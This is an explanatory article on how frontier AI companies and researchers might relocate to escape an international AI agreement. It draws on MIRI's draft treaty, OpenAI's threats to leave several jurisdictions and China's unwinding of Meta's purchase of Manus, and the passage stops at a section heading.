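# Relocation of AI companies and researchers beyond the reach of an international AI agreement

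## What an agreement would forbid and what leaving it would involve

Relocation here means moving an AI company's legal seat, hardware, staff or knowledge to another country to escape an international agreement on AI. Several groups of researchers have drafted or sketched such agreements. The states that signed (members) would either limit frontier AI development, meaning work on models as capable as the best in existence, or confine it to one project they ran together. A company that wanted to continue anyway could look for a state that had not signed (a non-member) to take it in and become its host state.

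No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures against the risks of AI are still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. The evidence on relocation therefore comes from draft treaties, from controls that individual countries already apply to AI firms, and from older cases in which governments restricted research or business and some of it moved.

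Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to operate according to which rules are lightest, and it is often legal. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that reappears outside the restricted area. If member countries closed a hundred research teams and fifteen started again in non-member countries, leakage would be 15 per cent. Economists use the same measure for carbon taxes, where it is sensible because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. For frontier AI the share can be misleading, because one strong team abroad with enough chips could defeat the purpose of the agreement, while fifteen weak teams might matter very little.

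### A halt or a joint project

Under a halt, members stop training AI models beyond some limit, and usually stop some research as well. Under a joint project, frontier development continues, but only inside a single programme that several states run in place of competing private companies. One could also follow the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, favours a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), rejects a joint global project for now, but names a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the halt later.

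A halt need not stop all AI development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which members would cap the computing power used to train a model and raise the cap in steps. Finke notes that such a cap alone would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

The choice between the two designs probably affects how tempting it is to leave. A lab that escaped a halt would have no lawful competitor at the frontier, and many researchers in member states would have lost their usual work and might be willing to follow it. A joint project could hire many of those researchers, and it would probably stay ahead of a newcomer with fewer chips. But unlike a halt, it would keep producing new knowledge and models that someone could take elsewhere.

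### The MIRI draft

This section uses the MIRI draft of November 2025, which has fifteen articles, as its worked example of a halt. The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would handle inspections and update the limits.

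The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic on a chip, and sets these limits:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
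- For further training of a model that already exists (post-training), the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

When MIRI wrote these limits, companies were already training models with far more compute than the limits allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A frontier lab that stayed in a member state could therefore no longer train frontier models, its main activity, but it could still sell access to its existing models.

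To back up its training limits, the draft would bar anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia designs for AI work. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. At the rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second per chip, they would need about a week of continuous running to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters could keep running existing models under supervision. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, has the same numerical limits under a fifteen-seat council and specifies that only members may own or operate chips that need such supervision.

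In a post on cheating by member states, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the controls on chips. Even 10,000, working at half their rated speed, could finish a training run at the banned threshold in less than two and a half days. MIRI's optimism depends on the number shrinking as chips wear out, and on a second set of controls that apply to research.

Those controls exist because better algorithms let the same chips do more. The draft restricts research on stronger or cheaper ways of training general-purpose models, on training across multiple sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that members must ban. Members could not assist banned research anywhere. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.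 MIRI concedes that it does not yet have a good working definition of restricted research.

MIRI thinks the research ban could be enforced mainly because few people would be able to break it in a way that mattered, which the draft puts at "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six leading developers on recent models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no such lists. Their central estimate is about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. They think only some hundreds are critical, and cite the head of an Amazon research lab who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. These estimates are rough and based on people doing the research. MIRI warned that verification would become harder if AI systems took over the work, and AI systems now do a growing share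 of it at the leading labs. A small group of emigrants with plenty of chips could therefore achieve more than one would expect from the 2025 headcounts.

### The parts of a frontier lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that can train models as capable as the best in existence. It consists of a legal entity, chips, money, staff, their know-how, and model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model). Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, can be used to show how loosely these parts are connected because it disclosed its finances in October 2026 ahead of a share sale.

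Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware but has its principal offices in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company can change its place of incorporation without moving its offices.

Anthropic rents most of the chips it uses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, but only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of the year. Its seven rental contracts, with firms including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, are worth $630 billion, and it cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that. If Anthropic left, it would leave the machines behind and still owe the rent it cannot cancel. Tully also reports that Anthropic has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which a government can freeze by ordering banks to block access to it.

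Staff can fly abroad and take what they remember, including tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Code and documents stay on the company's computers unless someone copies them. Model weights are also stored as a file, so one successful copy is enough to take the model abroad.

Each part of a relocation therefore falls under a different law and a different authority. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis from an American AI safety organisation, argues that a lab seeking independence from the US government would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and that the president could block the chips through export controls and the money through emergency economic powers. Model weights and know-how can fall under separate export rules. The US Commerce Department regulated exports of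 AI models under President Biden, a ChinaTalk contributor recalls, and it can require a licence before a foreign national inside the United States receives controlled technology.

This helps members because the parts are of limited use without one another, so a government that could withhold one essential part would not need to withhold all six. For example, researchers can develop ideas without chips but cannot train a frontier model, and a data centre full of chips is of little use for developing one without researchers.

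### Three kinds of departure

A whole company might relocate, taking its headquarters, its staff and as much of its property as it could. Redwood Research points out that the move would involve hundreds or thousands of employees and very large transfers of capital, and expects the government to notice and intervene.

Founders and researchers might instead resign and start again abroad, leaving behind the old company's contracts, weights and most of its money. Redwood Research accepts that existing American powers probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their private wealth, but doubts that their expertise alone would be enough to compete with the companies they had left. Redwood had in mind a situation in which the other American labs carry on. Its doubt is weaker under a halt, because those competitors would have stopped and the emigrants would not need to work quickly.

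Research might also move beyond the agreement's reach piecemeal, without a visible departure. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. No single state would see the whole activity, and much research on algorithms needs few chips. The draft therefore makes each member responsible for the part within its own jurisdiction.

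### The developer's choice

Whether any of these moves is worth making depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A simple inequality shows how they fit together. It is an illustration and not an estimate of how companies behave. Counting gains and losses from the developer's present position, leaving pays if

p × V − C − M − q × F > S

In this formula, p is the chance that the lab succeeds abroad and V is the value of that success. C is the cost of moving, and M is the existing sales that the developer would lose in member states. F is the penalty if members catch and punish the developer, and q is the chance that they do. S is what the developer expects to gain by staying, for instance from new products built on permitted models. The table shows two calculations with invented numbers, which differ only in V.

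| Billions of dollars (all invented) | Large prize | Enormous prize |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of success abroad | 500 | 10,000 |
| p × V, with p at 10% | 50 | 1,000 |
| C, cost of moving | 40 | 40 |
| M, sales lost | 60 | 60 |
| q × F, a 50% chance of losing 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Net value of leaving | −100 | 850 |
| S, value of staying | 200 | 200 |

The developer leaves only if the prize, V, is worth more than $3.5 trillion. At $500 billion, staying is better by a wide margin. At $10 trillion, the developer leaves even though it still expects a 90% chance of failure. For comparison, Tully gives an expected stock-market value for Anthropic of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, so someone who seriously believed that a lab abroad would be the first and only owner of superintelligence might well put V above $3.5 trillion.

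With the larger prize, penalties deter much less. If members doubled the cost of moving, the lost sales and the expected penalty, leaving would still be worth $700 billion, compared with $200 billion for staying. Cutting the chance of success from 10 per cent to 3 instead would reverse the decision, because leaving would be worth $150 billion. On these numbers, reducing a relocated lab's chance of success by keeping chips away from it would deter leaving more than fining it would.

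The calculation leaves out a lot. Founders who resign and leave on their own avoid most of C and M, which fall on the company, but they start with a lower p. Even a large V may not offset a prison sentence. V also counts only the developer's private gain. Someone who shares MIRI's belief that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone should assign V a negative value, and would not leave even if there were no penalty. The people who relocate will therefore tend to be those who think the danger is small.

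### How non-members could unravel an agreement

MIRI takes the problem seriously because it thinks a single reckless project anywhere would undo the benefit of every member's restraint. In the draft, its researchers roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also estimate that the next closest developer would probably undermine an American–Chinese agreement within a couple of years if there were no enforcement elsewhere.

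According to a November 2025 MIRI post, non-member states could weaken the coalition in several ways. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and the expense would weigh most on small countries still deciding whether to join. Members might also cheat by placing their own research in unmonitored countries, and even the suspicion of this would damage trust. Research in non-member states could also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires, which would make the agreed limits less effective.

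Talent flight makes each of these problems worse. MIRI argues that because there are few capable researchers, even a handful of emigrants would help a foreign programme disproportionately, and their home countries would lose the skills that a rival gained. A government that believed it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it might then try. Other states with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and race too if they doubted that they could stop the attempt.

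Companies would also lobby governments to stay out of the agreement. Those bearing the costs of compliance would do so because firms outside the agreement could undercut them. Those in non-member states would do so because they would collect the profits of success without paying for the damage of a catastrophe. If so, a relocated lab could do harm before it had trained anything, by giving its host state a domestic industry with a reason to oppose membership.

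MIRI concludes that an agreement could work without every state. Under its proposal, the United States, China and their close allies could jointly close the narrow supply chain for AI chips to outsiders. Members would offer supervised computing power as a reward for joining, ban imports of outsiders' AI services, and impose penalties that escalate as far as the use of force. The argument is fairly convincing on chips, provided that both the United States and China take part. It is less convincing on people, for whom MIRI proposes discouragement, the threat of arrest and paid posts in safer research.

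Even if the chip controls mostly hold, a member might not be able to leave the agreement quickly enough. Finke thinks a member would most likely withdraw because a non-member had acquired enough chips to catch up, and recommends a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The MIRI draft requires twelve months. A member that gave notice on the day a host state started building a data centre could therefore still be bound for eight months after it was finished. While bound, the member would have to rely on the coalition's sanctions or on force.

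## The threat to leave as a bargaining tool

A company can weaken a rule by warning that it will leave if the rule passes. Legislators who fear losing jobs, tax revenue or a lead over a rival country may then soften or drop it, and the company never has to move.

The warning can work even on legislators who think it is probably a bluff. Suppose a government puts the chance that the rule would drive the company out at r, the loss to the country if it went at L, and the benefit of the rule at B. On a simple view, the government gives way if

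r × L > B

If a company's departure would cost a country $20 billion and the rule it objects to is worth $1 billion, any chance of departure above 5 per cent is enough to justify giving way. This calculation omits one good reason to refuse, which is that a government that gives way once can expect other companies to make the same threat.

### Regulation as a game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies move in turn. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company's last option is to withdraw from the country's market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

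A company that threatens to leave is trying to influence the government's first move. Some companies do withdraw from markets. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google, which left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and note that Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. But withdrawing from a market is different from relocating, because a company can stop selling in a country where it never had a laboratory, or move a laboratory abroad and keep selling to its old customers. Public statements about "leaving" are often unclear about which is meant.

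Governments also exploit differences in regulation, by offering light rules to attract companies. Lancieri and colleagues cite President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, and think companies may read it as an invitation to shift operations to the United States. In 2025, the country competing hardest on light rules was already home to most of the leading labs, so those labs had little reason to look elsewhere.

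### What OpenAI said and did

Most of the documented cases involve OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. On 24 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that OpenAI might consider leaving Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act. The draft would have made companies disclose copyrighted material used to develop their systems. According to Reuters (2023), Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply first, called the draft "over-regulating", and added that he had heard it was going to be pulled back. Quartz reported his remark more bluntly, saying that OpenAI would "cease operating" if it could not comply.

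Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, which DW (2023) described as a U-turn. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that lawmakers would not be blackmailed by American companies. In the view of The Decoder (2023), OpenAI had never intended to lose more than 500 million potential customers to Google.

The EU passed the Act, which requires disclosure of some information about training data, and OpenAI stayed. By 2025 OpenAI was negotiating with the EU's AI Office over how detailed the disclosures should be. The remark may have had some effect on the final text, but Lancieri and colleagues give Mistral, a French developer, as their example of a company that partly succeeded in shaping the EU's rules to suit its own interests.

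OpenAI's next warning was milder and more specific. The British government was consulting on whether AI developers could copy protected works for training without a licence. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI asked for a broad exception that would allow this. It opposed the government's preferred plan, under which copyright owners could opt out, and predicted that the plan would push AI researchers to other countries and make it harder for OpenAI to expand its research staff in Britain. It said developers were "likely to deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more disclosure than other countries, and that expensive compliance would give them reasons to train models elsewhere. OpenAI also argued that Britain should not restrict training that was lawful in the country where it took place, which would leave developers who trained elsewhere free of the British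 rule.

OpenAI did not get the exception. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the government ruled out the broad exception and shelved the opt-out plan, so commercial training in Britain still requires a licence. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) links the retreat from the opt-out plan to a backlash during the consultation.

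About three weeks later OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main British data-centre project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs were right. Bloomberg also notes that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a share sale, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. Copyright was probably one reason among several.

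Meanwhile, OpenAI's research presence in Britain grew. In February 2026 the company had announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco, citing the talent there. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) put its research staff in the city at about 30. A week after the data-centre pause, it announced a permanent London office with room for 544 people, when it had about 200 employees there in total, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The warning therefore came partly true for computing but has not, so far, come true for people.

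The California case came closest to a trade. In 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in California and could have sued to stop the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* relays a report that executives had discussed leaving the state if it put up regulatory obstacles. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move. Altman later said publicly that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

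On 27 October 2025, OpenAI and Bonta signed a memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) in which OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. The promise to stay is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters out of the state. OpenAI also made safety commitments, including that a committee of the nonprofit would keep its power to halt the release of a model. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics found many gaps in the deal. According to Asianet Newsable, the Wall Street Journal reported that the assurance about staying helped to win approval.

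It is hard to say how much the threat to leave California helped OpenAI win approval there for its recapitalization. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had no headquarters to lose, yet it cleared the same plan a day later after a review of more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Circumstances in California also favoured the company, because one official had to decide about one firm, and the firm could have moved to another American state without losing its chips, its customers or its staff's right to work. None of these conditions would apply to a lab trying to escape an international agreement.

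### The silence over a superintelligence ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill much closer to the halt that MIRI proposes. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). No frontier lab appears to have said publicly that it would leave the United States because of the bill. The labs may have thought a threat unnecessary because the bill was so unlikely to pass.

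Some AI companies have asked for regulation. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block dangerous models. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and possibly a government power to block training. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, adds that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks may be right about motives, but a company that asks for the government to have the power to block its training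 runs is at least not threatening to leave because of that power.

Opponents of American rules seem to rely more on competition from China than on threats to leave. This concern also features in Revell (2026), *Top AI companies call for safety measures while critics warn regulation could stifle innovation*. OpenAI used the argument in March 2025, when it told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. The argument doesn't depend on anyone relocating, since companies that are already abroad could take the lead. But it would be much weaker against an agreement that included China.

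### Do rules drive development away?

People who expect a race to the bottom think that even modest compliance costs matter. Developers plan to spend tens of billions on data centres and can compare many countries before they build. If two sites are otherwise similar, a small difference in legal risk could determine which one they choose, and governments that know this will compete to have the lightest rules. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* points to Delaware, which earns about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes and has lost Tesla and SpaceX to Texas since it became easier for companies to leave. The article acknowledges that headquarters, managers and shareholders tie companies to places, but predicts that AI will loosen those ties because AI workers can move between data centres in a way that human staff cannot.

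In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the lead a country gains this way doesn't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets rather than away from them. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

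This is reasonable evidence about moderate rules, such as audits or disclosure, but weak evidence about a halt, which would forbid a frontier lab's main activity instead of making it somewhat more expensive. Vanishing leads could also help a lab that relocates. If rivals can catch up within about a year, a lab that restarts in a host state might be able to do so too, provided it can get the chips.

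Some campaigners for AI regulation doubt that AI companies would leave. They argue that the companies must value being near the San Francisco Bay Area's talent and investors, because they already pay very high rents and salaries to stay there. To escape American law, the companies would also have to stop doing business in the United States, and the campaigners find it hard to imagine them giving up American customers. Others answer that the companies could stay and still lose ground to foreign competitors. For instance, American cloud providers that found it too burdensome to train frontier models might offer their customers models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

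The two sides are partly talking about different things. OpenAI's record in Britain suggests that regulation can influence where a company builds its next data centre, but that the company keeps its researchers where it can hire skilled people.

### Telling a threat from a bluff

A threat to leave is credible if the company would be better off leaving once the rule is in force. The inequality in the previous section expresses this condition. Outsiders cannot observe most of its terms, but they can look for signs of whether it holds.

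Costly preparation is probably the best sign that a threat to leave is serious. A company that means to go will rent offices, order chips and arrange visas before it needs them. OpenAI is not known to have made such preparations when it threatened to leave Europe in 2023, and it withdrew the threat within two days. Pausing a data centre was more convincing because the company gave something up, although postponing a building is much easier than abandoning one.

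It also matters whether leaving would free the company from the rule. Some rules apply to whatever a company sells in a country, wherever it developed the product, and a company can escape them only by giving up the market. Giving up the market is more expensive when competitors stay and take the customers, as The Decoder pointed out about Google.

The company also needs somewhere to go and permission to take its assets there. In June 2026, after the United States restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Austria proposed that the EU consider hosting the company, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. An offer like this gives a lab some bargaining power even if the lab never mentions leaving. But The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that Alexander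 Pröll, the Austrian official behind the proposal, conceded that people would doubt it could be done. Redwood Research's analysis also suggests that the US government could stop such a move.

### Bargaining with many governments at once

Lancieri and colleagues extend their game to several countries and find four possible outcomes. The last column of the table applies each outcome to relocation.

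| Outcome | What governments do | What a company gains by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Each sets its own rules and tolerates some arbitrage | Lighter rules, with most markets still open |
| International harmonisation | They align their rules, for instance by treaty | Little, unless it leaves the whole group |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market sets a strict standard that companies adopt everywhere | Little, as long as it sells in that market |
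| Global fragmentation | Each insists on its own regime whatever the cost | Lighter rules, but fewer markets |

An agreement to limit frontier AI would be a form of harmonisation. An analysis based on the journal article *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) considers harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term because AI is too closely tied to security and industrial policy. It predicts "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. The article itself expects any harmonisation to form around clubs of countries with similar interests. A club that left out either the United States or China would leave companies an obvious place to relocate.

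If both countries joined, the usual threat to leave would lose much of its force. OpenAI's warnings to Britain all compared it with other jurisdictions. OpenAI argued that Britain should not require more disclosure than the EU, and that its copyright law should be as permissive as that of the United States or Singapore. If those jurisdictions adopted the same limits, a company could no longer make that comparison. Nor could a member grant a concession alone, because changing the limits would require the other members' consent.

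Companies would do better to make their threats early, while governments are still deciding whether to join and how to define restricted research. A legislature that must ratify the agreement is open to the same pressure as one considering a domestic bill, and if the US legislature refused, the whole agreement could fail.

Once a halt is in force, members lose less when a lab leaves, since they have already given up frontier training. Their fear is that the lab will continue the training somewhere they cannot inspect. That makes L very large for a government that shares MIRI's view of the danger, but it is a poor reason to relax the limits, because the same training would then happen at home. Such a government would do better to try to make the lab fail abroad. A founder who really intended to leave would have good reason to keep quiet, since a public threat would give members time to block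 the lab's access to chips and money.

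## Moving the company's legal seat

A company's legal seat is the country under whose law it exists. It is probably the easiest part of a frontier lab to move, because most of the work is legal paperwork. Some countries let a company transfer its registration abroad and remain the same legal person. Otherwise, the owners can set up a foreign company and exchange their shares for shares in it, which turns the old company into a subsidiary. The old company can also sell its code, contracts and equipment to a new foreign company and then close.

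Moving a company's legal seat changes which country's law governs dealings between its directors and shareholders, and may change where it owes taxes, but it doesn't move the engineers. If Anthropic moved its registration from Delaware to the Cayman Islands and changed nothing else, its staff in San Francisco would still be working in the United States, and an American ban on large training runs could still bind them. A new seat helps a company escape only if other parts of the lab move too, or if the ban covers only companies registered in the country that passed it.

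### The connections a state can rely on

A government that wants to keep control of a departed company can point to several connections with it:

- Incorporation: a state can regulate companies registered under its law, including what they do abroad. A company ends this connection by registering elsewhere.
- Staff and research: a state can regulate work done on its territory, whoever the employer is. To end this connection, the company has to move the work.
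- Nationality of the founders: a state can forbid its citizens to do something anywhere in the world. Emigrating does not end this connection, and changing citizenship usually takes years.
- Origin of the technology: a state can claim a say over technology developed on its soil even after the developer has left. Nothing the company does later can change where its technology came from.
- Effects at home: a state can claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that causes harm inside its borders. A company can stop selling there, but a government that feared a catastrophe could argue that the training itself endangered its population.

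Governments rarely dispute the first two grounds. They use nationality more selectively, and they often dispute origin and effects, especially when the work is legal in the country where it takes place. Origin is also hard to define for AI because a lab's methods draw on published research from many countries.

A state can also write its law so that a change of seat makes no difference. American tax law has done this since 2004. When an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent, the tax authorities treat the parent as American if the company's old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it and the group does no substantial business in the new country. Members of an AI agreement could adopt a similar test for labs.

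Claiming jurisdiction is much easier than enforcing it. A government cannot send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent, so it can act only on what is still within its reach, such as a bank account, a subsidiary, or a founder who comes home. China's treatment of the startup Manus in 2026 is the clearest test so far of how much a government can do to an AI company that has left.

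### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks, such as market research or writing software, with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Wuhan and Beijing and launched the agent in March 2025. Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a memorandum from the American law firm O'Melveny. Unlike DeepSeek, which trains its own models, Manus built software around existing Western ones, as China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains. Manus was therefore much easier to move than a frontier lab would be.

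Manus first ran into trouble with the US government. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, invested $75 million in the company in April 2025, and the US Treasury then looked into whether the deal broke rules on investing in sensitive technologies (Yan 2026, *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*). That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and cut its team in China from 120 people to 40.

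Manus did not get approval from Chinese regulators for its move to Singapore. Other Chinese technology firms had made similar moves often enough that the practice was nicknamed "Singapore-washing". Yan writes that Manus's relocation did not alarm Beijing at first. O'Melveny explains that companies use such moves to cope with conflicting American and Chinese restrictions. Manus was not escaping a limit on AI research, since China had not forbidden its work.

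In December 2025 the American company Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Manus had been worth roughly $500 million when Benchmark invested about eight months earlier, according to The Information. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners (Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025) and would stop operating in China. According to Yan, neither company notified the Chinese authorities.

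China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, citing export controls and national security. In March, officials summoned two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks. The authorities then barred both from leaving the country.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". Yan reports that Meta nevertheless indicated it would obey for now, while the White House objected to foreign interference in the American technology industry.

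Undoing the sale was awkward because Benchmark had already paid out its proceeds to its own investors. Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, told The Information that Meta would have difficulty recovering the purchase price from Manus's former shareholders. Meta first separated the companies' data, shutting Manus staff out of its internal systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, adds that Meta told its employees to phase out Manus and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

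China's reversal of the sale took the form of a second sale. Earlier Chinese backers of Manus, including the internet company Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG (formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia), bought Meta's shares in Manus for $2 billion, according to 财新网's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin. Their payment served as Meta's refund, so Meta did not have to pursue Benchmark, which appears to have kept its profit.

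Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August. According to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026), the company said it would delete data created by some users since 29 December 2025, to satisfy regulators in certain jurisdictions. The company formally resumed independent operation on 1 September, with Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, in charge again.

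### Who owns Manus now

Control of Manus has shifted towards Chinese investors. In August, 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Tencent would become the largest shareholder. An unnamed source in 杨's *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (2026) said regulators had directed the change of ownership so that Meta could leave, and expected Tencent to remain an outside investor with a minority stake.

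On 8 October the company announced a further funding round of more than US$500 million (S$639 million). The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The round probably diluted the earlier stakes, so Tencent may no longer be the largest shareholder.

Manus's legal seat is less settled than its ownership. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, 钛媒体's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* reported that Manus would keep Singapore as its main base. The October funding announcement came from a Beijing company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) calls the parent of Manus. AsiaOne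 adds that a Chinese joint venture could be a step toward a Hong Kong share listing, though not before 2027. If Manus becomes a Chinese joint venture, it will have moved its seat out of China and back within a few years.

### Why China used an investment rule

The NDRC did not say which law it was applying, but the order came from the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment. O'Melveny infers that the NDRC relied on the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures of 2021. These cover direct or indirect foreign investments that may affect national security, in sectors including information technology and other key technologies. The NDRC can review a deal that nobody reported, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. Manus was the first case in which the NDRC used the measures to undo a completed purchase.

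Chinese officials had also considered technology export controls, which could have covered the transfer of Manus's code to Singapore, and data rules, which could have covered the transfer of user information. But O'Melveny points out that neither lets regulators control who owns a business or cancel a sale. China might have punished Manus for exporting its technology without permission and still have left Meta as the owner.

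Competition law would have let regulators examine the merger itself, but it would also have required evidence of harm to competition, a long review, and a published decision with reasons. The investment measures allowed the NDRC to act quickly without explaining its decision. A member state whose courts require reasons could not easily copy this method, although it could pass a law that set out the grounds in advance.

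By December 2025 Meta was buying a Singapore business, so Manus could argue that no Chinese company had changed hands. The wording of the NDRC's order helped China avoid this difficulty, because it prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" without specifying a legal entity. O'Melveny reads this as a sign that China was looking past the corporate paperwork to the business that people had built in China. On that reading, China's claim rested mainly on the origin of the technology. The state broadcaster similarly said that the order was aimed at companies that "bathe" before going overseas, meaning they wash off their Chinese identity.

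Members of an AI agreement would need a rule that applied to a lab's departure itself, such as one requiring permission before the lab moved its research or model weights abroad. An investment review requires an investment, and Beijing took no public action against Manus during the months when it had only moved. If a frontier lab left with its existing owners and never sold a share to a foreigner, there might be no transaction for this kind of law to undo.

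### How far China's reach went

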